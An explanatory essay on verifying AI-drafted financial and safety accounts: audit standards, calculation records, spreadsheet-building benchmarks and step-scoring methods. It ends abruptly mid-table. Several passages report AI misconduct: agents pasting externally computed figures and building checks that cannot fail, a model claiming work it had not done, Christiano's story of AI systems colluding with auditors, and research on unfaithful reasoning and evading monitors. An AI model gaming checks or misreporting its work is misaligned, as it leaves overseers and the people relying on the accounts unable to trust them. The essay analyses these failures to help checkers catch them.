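# Checking AI-generated financial and safety accounts through their intermediate calculations

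## What a checker is asked to establish

An account is a document that states figures and conclusions about an organisation's finances, or about the safety of a system, for other people to rely on. Those people, such as a company's shareholders or a chemical plant's neighbours, rarely see the stock counts or valve tests behind it, so a person, a firm or, increasingly, an AI system checks it for them. AI systems now draft accounts too, and one proposal for keeping such accounts trustworthy is to require their intermediate calculations, the stated steps that lead from the inputs to each reported figure. Whether those steps help depends on what the checker is trying to find out.

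### Financial accounts and safety accounts

A financial account reports what an organisation owns, owes, earns or expects to earn. It can be a set of annual statements, a ledger, a single estimate or a forecasting model that a company gives its bank. Suppose a wholesaler reports that customers owe it $2,000,000, that it expects never to collect 3% of this, and that the debts are therefore worth $1,940,000. A bank may grant or refuse a loan based on that last figure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. *AS 1000*, its standard on auditors' general duties, lists a broad range of readers who use financial statements: existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders, other creditors and anyone else who uses them.

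A safety account describes how a system can fail and how often, and concludes that the risk is acceptable for a stated use. For example, the operator of a chemical plant might report that it tested an emergency valve 5,000 times and that the valve failed to close twice. That is 0.0004 failures per test, below the regulator's limit of 0.001. The regulator, the insurer, the plant's workers and the people who live nearby all rely on this account. Developers of AI models write similar accounts about their models, with test questions in place of valve closures. Readers of a safety account are often in a worse position than a bank, which can decline a loan. People who live near the plant cannot easily move, and if failures are rare, a wrong figure may take years to show.

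AI systems already draft both financial and safety accounts. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, reports an interview with Ian Schnoor, who heads a body that accredits financial modellers. Schnoor says AI tools first became able to build strong financial models in February 2026 and were "lousy" before that. This is one expert's judgement, not a measurement. He adds that nobody will get a good model out of these tools without already knowing how to build one. The head of an accrediting body might be expected to think so, but the list of errors published with the interview gives his view some support. An AI system has also drafted a licensing document for a nuclear reactor.

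### Four questions

A checker who receives either kind of account has four things to find out.

1. Do the steps compute? Given the stated inputs, does each step yield the stated result?
2. Are the inputs true and complete? Does each one match something in the world, and is anything missing?
3. Does the work reproduce? If someone runs the producer's program, model or test again, does the same output appear?
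4. Are the assumptions sound? These are the inputs and choices of method that rest on judgement, so that no record can settle them.

The wholesaler's arithmetic is correct, since 97% of $2,000,000 is $1,940,000. But if $300,000 of the invoices have no customer behind them, the real debts come to $1,700,000 and the same calculation gives $1,649,000. The valve arithmetic is also correct, since 2 divided by 5,000 is 0.0004. But suppose that every entry in the log is true and technicians left out six further failures because they blamed the test rig. If the valve was actually at fault, the rate is 8 in 5,006, or about 0.0016, and the valve breaches the limit.

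To find invented entries, a checker starts with the ledger and looks for outside evidence of what it records, but to find missing entries, the checker starts with outside evidence and sees whether the ledger includes them. Auditors call this choice of starting point the direction of testing. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit evidence (ISA 500), illustrates it with the bills a company owes. An auditor worried that the company has overstated them can test the recorded bills. If the worry is understatement, the recorded bills are irrelevant, and the auditor looks at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' own statements instead.

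Reproduction is a separate check, which establishes that a figure came out of the program and is stable. If the wholesaler's program runs a second time on the same file, it should return $1,940,000 again, still including the fictitious invoices. This check is useful for AI-built accounts because, according to ICAEW, common errors of AI tools include giving different answers to the same request and leaving "dead numbers", constants typed in where a formula should be. A checker who only recomputes can miss a dead number, because a typed-in 1,940,000 matches the recomputed figure exactly but doesn't update when the debts change.

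The checker still has to assess the assumption that 3% of the debts will go unpaid. That rate may come from three good years, and the wholesaler's largest customer may have just filed for insolvency. At 10%, the debts would be worth $1,800,000. No document contains the true rate, because the customers have not yet paid or failed to pay. The plant's account also implicitly assumes that a valve on a clean rig at room temperature behaves like a valve in a real emergency. Running the rig another 5,000 times would reduce the statistical uncertainty about the valve's performance on the rig, but it would not test that assumption.

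The answer to one question does not settle the others. An account with an addition error, for example, may still rest on true inputs and sensible assumptions. The questions are ordered mostly by how hard they are to answer. Anyone with a spreadsheet can recompute a product, but judging a default rate takes someone who knows the field.

Auditing standards also separate these matters. In IAASA's example, evidence that stock exists does not replace evidence of its value. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American counterpart of ISA 500, sorts the claims in financial statements into five classes: that the items exist or occurred, that none are missing, that the amounts are right, that the company holds the rights and owes the obligations, and that the presentation is proper. If a company has used an outside specialist, such as an actuary, the auditor must examine the specialist's data, significant assumptions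 and methods separately. The actuary seems a good analogy for an AI system that builds an estimate, though it is only an analogy because the standard defines a specialist as a person or firm.

Checks that cannot fail are a particular problem. A balance sheet's assets must equal its liabilities plus the owners' equity, so many people take a sheet that balances as a sign of careful work. ICAEW tells reviewers of AI-generated models to make sure that nobody has forced the balance with a plug, a figure worked out backwards to close the gap. A plug makes the two sides agree whatever is wrong elsewhere, so a reviewer can recompute the account and get the same figures, but the balance is no evidence that they are right.

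Asking the producer does not help much. Schnoor describes asking an AI tool about links to external files in a model. The tool gave a wrong answer, then readily admitted the mistake when he pointed out the links. Auditors have long had a rule about relying on people's answers. Under both standards, inquiry (putting questions to the company's own people) is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that the figures are free of serious error, and there is no obvious reason to rely more heavily on a chatbot's answers.

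### Recalculation, reperformance and assurance

Recalculation is one of the two procedures in the standards that come closest to checking intermediate calculations. The PCAOB defines it as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information". IAASA refers to "documents or records" instead of "information" and adds that the auditor may do it by hand or electronically. Recalculation establishes only whether the steps are computed correctly.

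In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company has already carried out. If a clerk matches the ledger against the bank statement each month, the auditor matches the same two documents again. This is more demanding than re-running, in which the checker executes the producer's own program again and so repeats any mistakes in it. An auditor who does the matching independently might get a different result from the clerk's. If the bank statement is false, however, the auditor's reconciliation will be false too.

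IAASA's definition of reperformance covers procedures that were part of the company's internal control, whoever or whatever performed them, while the PCAOB's covers procedures that "company personnel" performed. An AI system is not personnel. The difference mattered little until recently, because the PCAOB's wording dates from a time when a person always did the work. Even now, probably no auditor would refuse to reperform a reconciliation because an AI system produced it.

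On 5 August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), proposed changes to ISA 500 and two related standards. The changes include a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose principles over rules for particular technologies, so the revised standards will probably not include a separate test for AI-drafted figures. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

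Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. They reach it by reducing audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to change a reader's decision. Absolute assurance is impossible because audits have inherent limitations, according to IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*. Neither source gives a percentage for "high".

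A checker can be almost certain of the arithmetic, for example that 97% of $2,000,000 is $1,940,000, and may then be too confident about the other questions, which are harder to settle. Doubts also add up. If a checker were 95% sure of a yes to each of the four questions, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four were correct would be 0.95^4, or about 81%. The doubts are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, so this figure shows only that confidence in all four answers together is lower than confidence in each one.

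Auditors of financial statements must follow these standards. Whoever checks the chemical plant's valve figures doesn't have to, but can use the same vocabulary fairly easily.

### Two meanings of "without adversarial parties"

When people ask whether calculations make an account checkable "without adversarial parties", they may mean that the producer is not trying to deceive anyone, or that the account has no assigned opponent, such as a short-seller, an opposing expert in a lawsuit or a team paid to break the safety argument. Either can be true without the other. For example, an honest plant operator may face a hostile expert at a public hearing, while nobody may have the job of challenging a fraudulent wholesaler's account.

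Under *AS 1000*, the auditor in an ordinary audit must assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. A standard that strengthens and clarifies the duty to look for fraud applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). The auditor is still not the company's opponent. The PCAOB requires independence from the company and impartial judgement, and the auditor, unlike a short-seller, has to weigh the evidence for management's claims as well as the evidence against them. Auditors need not be experts in spotting forged documents, and have to investigate further only when something suggests that a document may not be authentic or that someone has altered it without telling them.

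The difference between the two meanings matters because it affects where the errors are. Honest mistakes occur more or less anywhere, including where the checker looks, but a deceiver who knows that the checker examines every invoice above $10,000 will invent invoices for $9,000.

AI systems that produce accounts fit badly into this scheme. If a developer trains a system by rewarding it for accounts that pass review, training can favour errors that reviewers miss, because those errors go unpunished. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants to mislead anyone. Whether to call the result deception is partly a question of definition, but either way the checker faces errors in the places where a deceiver would have put them.

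### Judging accounts by their results

In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote a story that takes this worry to its conclusion. Machine-learning systems run factories, and others use complicated forecasts and machine-written audits to invest in companies. People gradually lose the ability to judge a factory design or an argument for an investment. They rely on results instead. Shareholders get paid, and people's bank balances go up.

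In one early failure, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and an excellent fourth-quarter report appears with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly. When an audit is later corrected, they train the systems on the corrected figures with a heavy penalty, and they also audit the auditors. This works for a time, but it rewards the systems for making sure that nothing ever comes to look wrong. By the end, people can learn whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, whose judgements have been shaped by the same reward. The reports don't show it when the sensors and records finally fail.

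The story is invented, so it is not evidence of how often AI systems falsify accounts. Christiano said he had made alignment harder and the outcome worse than he expected, though he had also made society more competent. The story does show how a false account could escape notice. The fourth-quarter report would have failed a simple check of its inputs, because a checker who traced the revenue to customers' payments would have found none. Judging by results replaced the other four questions with a fifth, whether things turned out well, which can be answered only late and only for failures that somebody can see.

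Intermediate calculations are meant to keep the original four questions answerable, but they can do so only while someone can follow them. The machines in Christiano's story are also based on calculations, but people can verify those only by experiment.

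## Deciding what the account must show

A checker can follow a calculation only if the producer hands over enough of it. The calculation record is everything the checker receives: the inputs, steps, code, assumptions and results.

A company has sold 12,000 coffee machines, each with a one-year guarantee. Some of them will fail, so the company's accounts include a warranty provision, which is money set aside for repairs it expects to pay for. An AI system drafts the figure from a failure rate of 3% and a repair cost of £40. That gives 12,000 × 0.03 = 360 claims, and 360 × £40 = £14,400. The published accounts may contain only the £14,400, and readers can't work out the number of claims or the repair cost from that total, since 720 claims at £20 would give the same provision.

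### The fields of the record

Each step needs a number, so that other steps can refer to it, and a plain name for the quantity it yields. The name matters because the arithmetic can be correct even when the answer is the wrong quantity. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) build financial spreadsheets. One question asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital, which was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance, 933.6 million.

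Every input needs a source that a stranger could find. Poeltl and colleagues sensibly define a source as a specific place, such as a page of a company filing, with a date where dates matter. If an input has no outside source, the modeller must label it as a judgement and give an owner and a date. A bare reference to management is not enough. Oddly, they rank this among their least important criteria, worth about 0.6% of the total score. That may suit a colleague who can ask the modeller where a number came from, but an outside checker usually can't ask, so the source is one of the most important fields for them.

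The account should give each operation as the formula or code itself, because a description such as "expected claims, based on sales" fits almost any calculation. It should also state units, because correct arithmetic on the wrong unit gives a wrong figure. If the 3% failure rate is monthly rather than annual, and applies to repaired machines too, there will be 4,320 claims in the year, costing £172,800. Rounding matters too, because a failure rate rounded to 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which puts the provision between £12,000 and £16,800. Giving the rate to one decimal place, as 3.0%, narrows the range to between £14,160 and £14,640.

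Assumptions need their own field because they are easy to miss in the other fields. The 3% may be correct for last year's machines, but applying it to this year's assumes that the new ones are no worse.

The record should also include the versions of the software and the AI model. Two programs can handle the same file differently. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, describes an agent that recalculated a workbook in LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel. The workbook contained circular formulas, which Excel can resolve, and the agent got 1,044 errors across 1,782 formulas. The model version matters mainly for re-running the request, since a newer model may answer it differently.

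A full record of the warranty provision could look like this, with invented names and dates:

- Reported figure: warranty provision at 30 June 2026, £14,400
- Request to the AI system: "Estimate the cost of guarantee repairs on machines sold in June 2026"
- Software: Excel 2024, workbook version 2
- AI model: Model M, version 4.1, run on 10 July 2026
- Reviewer: the company's financial controller, 13 July 2026

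| Step | Quantity | Inputs and source | Operation | Unit | Rounding | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines sold | Sales ledger, June 2026 | Machines invoiced less machines returned | machines | none | none | 12,000 |
| 2 | Failure rate | Repair log and sales ledger for machines sold in the year to June 2025 | Repairs under guarantee ÷ machines sold | claims per machine sold, over one year | 0.1 percentage point | New machines fail as often as last year's (financial controller, 10 July 2026) | 3.0% |
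| 3 | Repair cost | Repair firm's invoices, year to June 2026 | Average | £ per claim | £1 | Prices stay the same (financial controller, 10 July 2026) | £40 |
| 4 | Expected claims | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 1 × step 2 | claims | whole claims | none beyond step 2 | 360 |
| 5 | Warranty provision | Steps 3 and 4 | Step 3 × step 4 | £ | £1 | Interest is negligible over one year | £14,400 |

How far back the record should trace each figure is a matter of judgement. Step 2 divides one count by another, and a checker could reasonably ask for both counts. A sensible place to stop is a figure the checker can find in a document kept for another purpose, such as an invoice.

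### Following a figure back

The entries form a graph in the mathematical sense, where each entry is a point and an arrow runs from each input to the result that uses it. Here, arrows run from 12,000 and 3% to 360, and from 360 and £40 to £14,400. A checker can follow the arrows back from the reported figure to the ledger, the repair log and the invoices in at most two steps. The checker can also follow them forwards to see what an error would affect. If the sales ledger is wrong, the number of claims and the provision are also wrong, but the repair cost is unaffected.

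For this to work, every reported figure must be a point in the graph, and every point without an incoming arrow must be either an input with a source or a labelled assumption. If £14,400 is typed in with no incoming arrow or source, a checker can't trace where it came from. Each input should also appear only once. If the failure rate is on two sheets and somebody updates only one, a checker may trace one figure back to 3% and not notice that another depends on 4%.

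Loops make this harder, and some of them are legitimate. In a common method of valuing a company, the value depends on a discount rate, which itself depends on the value of the company's shares. Modellers start with a guess and recompute until the value they put in matches the value that comes out. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses $60 million, gets a valuation of $80 million and reports it without recomputing. A record can list the last round as ordinary steps, along with the gap between the two values when the modeller stopped. The checker then puts the final value back in and sees whether the same value comes out.

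Real graphs are much larger than the one for the coffee machines. The reference solutions that Yen and colleagues used contain a median of 933 function calls, and the solution to one hard task has 20,925 formulas. No checker will read all of those, but with a graph, the checker can choose one figure and look only at the entries used to calculate it.

### Prose, spreadsheet formulas and programs

A producer can present the same calculation as prose, a spreadsheet or a program, and an outside reader can check different things in each.

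In prose, the company might write that it expects about 3% of its machines to fail, at roughly £40 a repair, and has set aside £14,400. An outsider who knows the sales figure can redo the multiplication, as can an AI system that scores reasoning step by step. However, the text doesn't update when the sales figure changes, so someone has to notice that it is out of date. "About" and "roughly" also allow other totals. The advantage of prose is that it can easily include reasons, such as why last year's failure rate should apply to this year's machines.

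Someone who didn't build the spreadsheet can click on the £14,400 provision, see that the cell multiplies two others, and trace those to their sources. They can also change 3% to 4% and see whether the provision rises to £19,200. If it doesn't, somebody has probably typed in a number where there should be a formula. Most lenders and regulators can do these checks without training, which is an advantage over code.

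Spreadsheets have weaknesses too. Formulas normally refer to cells by position, so a reader has to look up what each cell represents. A total can also omit a row without warning. In one of Yen and colleagues' illustrations, a sum covers three salespeople but leaves out $6,700 from a fourth. ICAEW adds that AI tools are "notorious" for changing formulas partway across a forecast, so a checker can't assume December is correct because January is.

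A program can name the quantities in step 4, as in `claims = units_sold * failure_rate`. A stranger with the code and the data can run the program, test it on made-up inputs with a known answer, and compare two versions line by line. But the stranger must know how to read code and get it running on another machine. Someone also has to transfer the output to the account, and may copy it from an earlier run.

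For most accounts, it is probably best to give the steps in a spreadsheet or program and the assumptions in prose. A program seems better when there are thousands of similar steps, such as daily balances over ten years, and a spreadsheet seems better when the reader is unlikely to code.

### Spreadsheets built by AI agents

AI agents can now build whole workbooks from a set of instructions, and the two MBABench studies give detailed evidence on whether a checker could follow the result. Yen and colleagues took tasks from modelling competitions and a training course for financial analysts. They scored each workbook on accuracy, formulas and format, using an AI judge whose verdicts matched human experts' 92% of the time. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard tasks.

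Some of the most worrying failures for a checker involved correct answers. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Anthropic's Claude pasted in correct results that it had computed outside the spreadsheet. In another task, Claude's Excel add-in typed in an entire model, including revenue figures that should have been calculated by multiplying orders by price. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 entered 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets as plain numbers. Yen and colleagues note that the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro usually typed in the right values, so these agents could evidently do the calculations somewhere. This matters little to someone who only wants the answer, but a checker can't see any of the steps between the inputs and the result.

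Poeltl and colleagues made the rules stricter. They wrote 101 new tasks and 129 criteria, and gave every agent a guide to the expected conventions. A workbook passes if all its answers are correct and it breaks only a few of the other criteria. It fails if any answer is a typed-in number, even a correct one, because nobody can tell whether the workbook produced the number or the agent copied it from another program. The top agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the company's coding tool, Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark lists the next two agents at 7.9%, or 8 tasks out of 101.

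The 84% of the top agent's workbooks that failed don't necessarily contain wrong figures, because many of the criteria concern layout. One agent answered all 130 questions in a difficult task correctly but failed, partly because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, which made them difficult to change. On the correctness of answers alone, the best agent scored 59% on tasks of medium difficulty and above, and the best score on hard tasks was 45%. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, has an accuracy of 76.67%, though the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Poeltl and colleagues report no pass rate for human modellers. Their AI judge missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found, so the 16% pass rate may overestimate how many workbooks are acceptable.

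Among workbooks with a wrong answer, Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% to misread instructions, 28% to a lack of professional judgement, and only 11% to building the model incorrectly from clear instructions. For the strongest group of agents, misreading and poor judgement together accounted for 85%. As agents improve, a checker who has only the steps will probably find fewer of the remaining errors, because the steps will correctly compute the wrong thing. The warranty record therefore includes the original request.

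Agents also build useless checks. In one task, Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. xAI's Grok 4.6 built a warning flag that counted cells containing the word "FAIL". When a check broke and returned an error code instead, the flag still showed "OK". A polished appearance is therefore weak evidence that a workbook is sound. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), which ranks models by which spreadsheets people prefer, supports this. Its expert reviewers found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow good practice in finance.

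### When the written steps are not the model's own

The steps an AI model writes down may not be the ones it used to reach its answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that description from text written by people.

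The problem extends beyond arithmetic. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Later that year, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported a more hopeful result. A model has difficulty hiding what it is doing when the task is too hard to solve without writing out steps. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

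A checker can confirm a stated calculation without knowing anything about the model. For example, 12,000 × 0.03 is 360 whether the model multiplied, remembered or guessed. Claims about the work done are nearly as easy to check, as long as the checker opens the file. Grok 4.20 once told its users that it had built a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model", but Yen and colleagues found that it had added no formulas.

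A checker can verify only part of a stated reason for a judgement. Suppose the AI system writes that it chose 3% because this year's machines have the same pump as last year's. The checker can find out whether the pumps are the same, but not whether that is why the system chose 3%. It may have done so because the request mentioned last year's provision, or because the finance director seemed to want a low figure.

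The system's actual reason for choosing 3% seems irrelevant for a single estimate with one clearly best value. If the pumps are the same and pumps cause most failures, 3% is reasonable whatever led the system to it, and nobody can inspect a human accountant's motives either. The actual reason matters more when several values are defensible. A producer that favours low provisions could choose 2.5% this year and find a respectable reason, then do the same for every other estimate in the accounts. Each reason would be defensible, but the total would still be too low. The stated reason is also a poor guide to what the system will do next year, when the pump changes.

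So the record should include the evidence for 3% and list the other rates that evidence would support. A reader can check both. The system's explanation of why it preferred 3% is worth reading for further things to check, but it can't replace the evidence or the list.

### The experienced-auditor test

Auditors have a long-standing test for how much to write down, although it applies to their own working papers and not to the company's calculations. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023) requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work. PCAOB's *AS 1215* includes almost the same test. This reader must be able to understand the procedures, results, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Under FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), an older edition of the international standard, the reader must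 also be able to understand the significant judgements behind the conclusions.

The test carries over fairly easily to AI-drafted accounts. The company could give the warranty record to a competent stranger and see whether that person can arrive at £14,400 without asking anyone. IAASA requires the stranger to have practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's business environment, so the record doesn't have to explain what a provision is. The "no previous connection" requirement is harder to meet, because people who worked on a calculation tend to fill its gaps from memory. For an AI checker, the equivalent is probably a new session that contains only the record.

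Both standards allow spoken explanations to clarify the written documents, but not to replace them. The same should apply to a chatbot's later explanation of a figure. The PCAOB also expects more documentation where the work involves more judgement, and gives accounting estimates as an example. So the warranty record should explain the failure rate in a page or two and the final multiplication in a line.

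It is less clear whether the record should include the model's raw reasoning, the long working text that many models write before they answer. The FRC edition does not require auditors to keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, which suggests that the producer can leave the raw reasoning out. But AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information they have identified on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions. Suppose the AI system found that the newest batch of machines was failing at 5%, which would mean a provision of £24,000 if all 12,000 machines failed at that rate. The record should include this finding even if the system had a good reason to set it aside, but a producer that treats all of the working text as preliminary thinking can drop it without anyone noticing. The producer should therefore probably give the checker the raw reasoning on request,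 so that the checker can look for facts missing from the record.

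## Recomputing the steps

The simplest place to start checking the warranty record is the arithmetic. For each row, the checker carries out the stated operation on the inputs exactly as recorded and compares the answer with the recorded result. Step 4 should give 360 claims, and step 5 should give £14,400. The checker can verify the inputs themselves later.

Checking only the total can miss what accountants call compensating errors, which cancel each other out. Suppose the record instead says 300 claims at £48 each, which also comes to £14,400. A checker who has worked out an independent figure of £14,400 will see no difference, and neither will one who recomputes only step 5. But two earlier steps are wrong, because 3.0% of 12,000 is 360 and the repair firm's invoices average £40. These errors matter even though the provision is right, because people use the other figures too. If the company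 orders spare pumps for 300 repairs, it will be 60 short. If somebody later corrects the repair cost but not the number of claims, the provision will wrongly fall to £12,000.

Units also need recomputing. Machines times claims per machine gives claims, and claims times pounds per claim gives pounds. If the repair firm quotes its prices in pence, step 5 gives pence, and a total labelled in pounds is wrong. Comparing units can also reveal a wrong operation. For example, dividing claims by pounds per claim doesn't give an amount of money.

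### Relations across the account

An account can be wrong even when every step is calculated correctly from its inputs, for instance when two sheets use different values for the same input. Checkers can find many such errors by testing accounting identities, which are relations between figures that hold in any correct set of accounts.

In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction goes into at least two accounts, and its debits must equal its credits. To set up the provision, the company debits warranty expense by £14,400 and credits the provision by the same amount. If someone swaps two digits and credits £41,400, the totals will differ by £27,000. A difference divisible by 9, like this one, often means swapped digits. However, the totals will still agree if the company enters £41,400 on both sides, charges the wrong expense account or leaves the transaction out.

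Assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity. Ignoring tax, the new provision raises liabilities by £14,400 and the expense lowers equity by £14,400, so the two sides stay equal. If an AI system adds the provision but omits the expense, the balance sheet will be £14,400 out, unless something has forced it to balance.

An opening balance plus the period's movements must equal the closing balance. Suppose the company sells no machines in July and pays for 30 repairs at £40 each, or £1,200. The provision should fall from £14,400 to £13,200. A program that adds the payments instead of subtracting them will report £15,600, which is £2,400 too high. An error of exactly twice the payments typically comes from a wrong sign. The checker can also calculate the closing balance from the 330 expected claims that remain, since 330 × £40 is £13,200. Comparing the two results is a useful test because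 they come from different figures. If the producer had worked out the payments by subtracting the closing balance from the opening one, the opening balance and movements would always give the closing balance, whatever the company had actually paid.

Subtotals must also add up, and software can test this for the many companies that file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. XBRL calculation rules list the items that make up a total and give each a weight of +1 or −1. For gross profit, revenue has a weight of +1 and cost of sales has a weight of −1. Rounding can make correct totals look wrong. If two items of £1.4 million add up to £2.8 million, accounts rounded to the nearest million show two items of £1 million and a total of £3 million. The newer version of the rules, Calculations 1.1, therefore treats each rounded figure as a range. Here the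 items could add up to anything from £1 million to £3 million, and the total could be anything from £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The ranges overlap, so the software reports no error. These rules only relate figures for the same date or period, so testing an opening balance against a closing one requires a separate formula.

### FinChain

Researchers have automated some of this checking to measure how well AI models calculate. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses templates for financial problems. Each template is a short program that picks random numbers, generates a question and computes each step of the solution. One template is about the interest earned on an investment at a fixed rate, compounded quarterly. For $5,000 at 6% for two years, the program first computes the final balance, 5,000 × 1.015^8 = $5,632.46, then subtracts the deposit to get $632.46 in interest. Since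 each run can use new numbers, a model can't have memorised the answer.

FinChain covers 58 topics in 12 areas of finance, with five templates per topic. The easiest templates average two steps and the hardest about four, so the chains are short compared with a real financial model. Language models helped to draft the templates, and financial experts then found faults in 29 of the 290. Twelve of the faulty templates had problems with units, rounding or how they represented numbers, while only three had errors of arithmetic or logic, which is a good reason to check units carefully.

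Xie and colleagues score each answer with a measure called ChainEval:

- Step score = similarity of wording × number match
- ChainEval = 0.9 × DTWGate + 0.1 × FAC

The similarity of wording runs from 0 to 1. The number match is 1 if the model's result is within 5% of the reference result and 0 otherwise. DTWGate lines up the model's steps with the reference steps in order, allowing for extra or missing ones, and scores the alignment. If the distance between each pair of steps is 1 minus their step score, DTWGate is the average step score along the alignment. FAC, or final answer correctness, is 1 if the final answer is within 5% of the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

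In the last two steps of the warranty calculation, for example, the reference has 360 claims and then £14,400. Suppose the wording similarity is 0.8 for the first of these steps and 0.7 for the second.

| Model's answer | Step scores | DTWGate | FAC | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 claims, £14,400 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.775 |
| 350 claims, £14,000 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.775 |
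| 300 claims at £48, £14,400 | 0 and 0.7 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.415 |
| 360 claims, £15,400 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.360 |

ChainEval heavily penalises the compensating error, which a check of the final answer would miss. But it gives a figure of 350 claims the same score as 360, even though 350 is wrong, and it gives a perfect calculation only 0.775 because the wording differs from the reference.

The study tested 26 models. GPT-5 scored 66.6 out of 100 on ChainEval and 82.0 on final answers. GPT-5-mini had the highest ChainEval score, at 67.2, and GPT-4.1 had the highest final-answer score, at 84.7. Small models varied widely. Mathstral scored 59.9 on ChainEval and MetaMath scored 7.9, although both are tuned for mathematics.

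Different wording would lower the score too, so a score of 66.6 doesn't mean that a third of GPT-5's steps were wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that, for some models, the gap between the two scores shows that correct answers can come from faulty reasoning. This is possible, but their experts' ratings give it little support. The experts rated 100 responses separately for reasoning and for the final answer. The two ratings had a rank correlation above 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings, so in that sample at least, good answers mostly came with good steps.

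All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. *RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) extended the approach to Russian, with 172 topics and 5,280 questions, but tested only eight small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). They averaged 0.65 out of 1 on their steps, but only 29.4% of their final answers were correct. Arabov concludes that the models can set out a calculation but often fail to carry it through. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which allows a 15% error in steps but only 5% in final answers. In addition, 5.7% of responses had no final answer.

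Reference solutions are worth recomputing too, because even RusFinChain's own printed examples contain discrepancies, which anyone with a calculator can find from the steps shown. One example gives the value of 50,000 roubles after two years at 7.5%, compounded quarterly, as 58,123.45, but the stated formula gives 58,011.08. Another gives 33.33 − 41.68 as 0, when the difference is −8.35. The result is an option's time value, which shouldn't be negative, so the solution presumably replaces negative results with zero without saying so. In a third, a model calculates tax of 25,705 roubles instead of 25,805.26. The example counts this as wrong, although the error is only 0.4% and the rule allows 5%. These mistakes may be in the paper and not in the dataset, although Arabov describes the dataset's examples as "guaranteed to be internally consistent".

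### Stated inputs or a reference solution

FinChain compares each step with a solution worked out in advance. Someone checking a real account rarely has such a solution and has to check each step against its stated inputs instead. The two methods can give different results for the same step.

Suppose step 4 says that 3% of 12,000 is 300, and step 5 then says that 300 × £40 is £12,000. Step 5 is correct given its stated inputs, but both steps are wrong when checked against the reference. Some tests of mathematical proofs also mark down steps that inherit an error. For example, the grading instructions quoted in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) count any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. Judging steps on their stated inputs is more useful to somebody who has to repair the account, because it identifies step 4 as the source of the error. A reader deciding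 which figures to trust also needs to know that step 5 is unreliable, and can learn this by following the arrows forward from step 4.

Comparing steps with a reference can also penalise a valid calculation. The producer might multiply 0.03 by £40 to get an expected cost of £1.20 per machine, then multiply that by 12,000 machines to get £14,400. Both steps are correct, but neither yields the 360 claims in the reference.

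On the other hand, a reference can expose a wrong method. Another of Arabov's examples asks for the real return on an investment that earns 12.33% while inflation is 4.55%. The model subtracts inflation from the return and gets 7.78%. The subtraction is correct, but the proper formula, 1.1233 ÷ 1.0455 − 1, gives 7.44%. A checker who only recomputes the stated operation will miss this error, so someone must also check whether each formula is right for the quantity being calculated.

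A 5% tolerance keeps each figure within 5% of the correct one when figures are checked against a reference, but when each step is checked against its stated inputs, it can add its own error to those before it. Suppose the warranty calculation also allows for a 10% rise in repair prices and then adds 25% for overheads. If every step comes out 4% too high for its stated inputs, each one passes the check, but the final figure is more than 5% too high.

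| Step | Correct result | Stated result | Error against stated inputs | Error against correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
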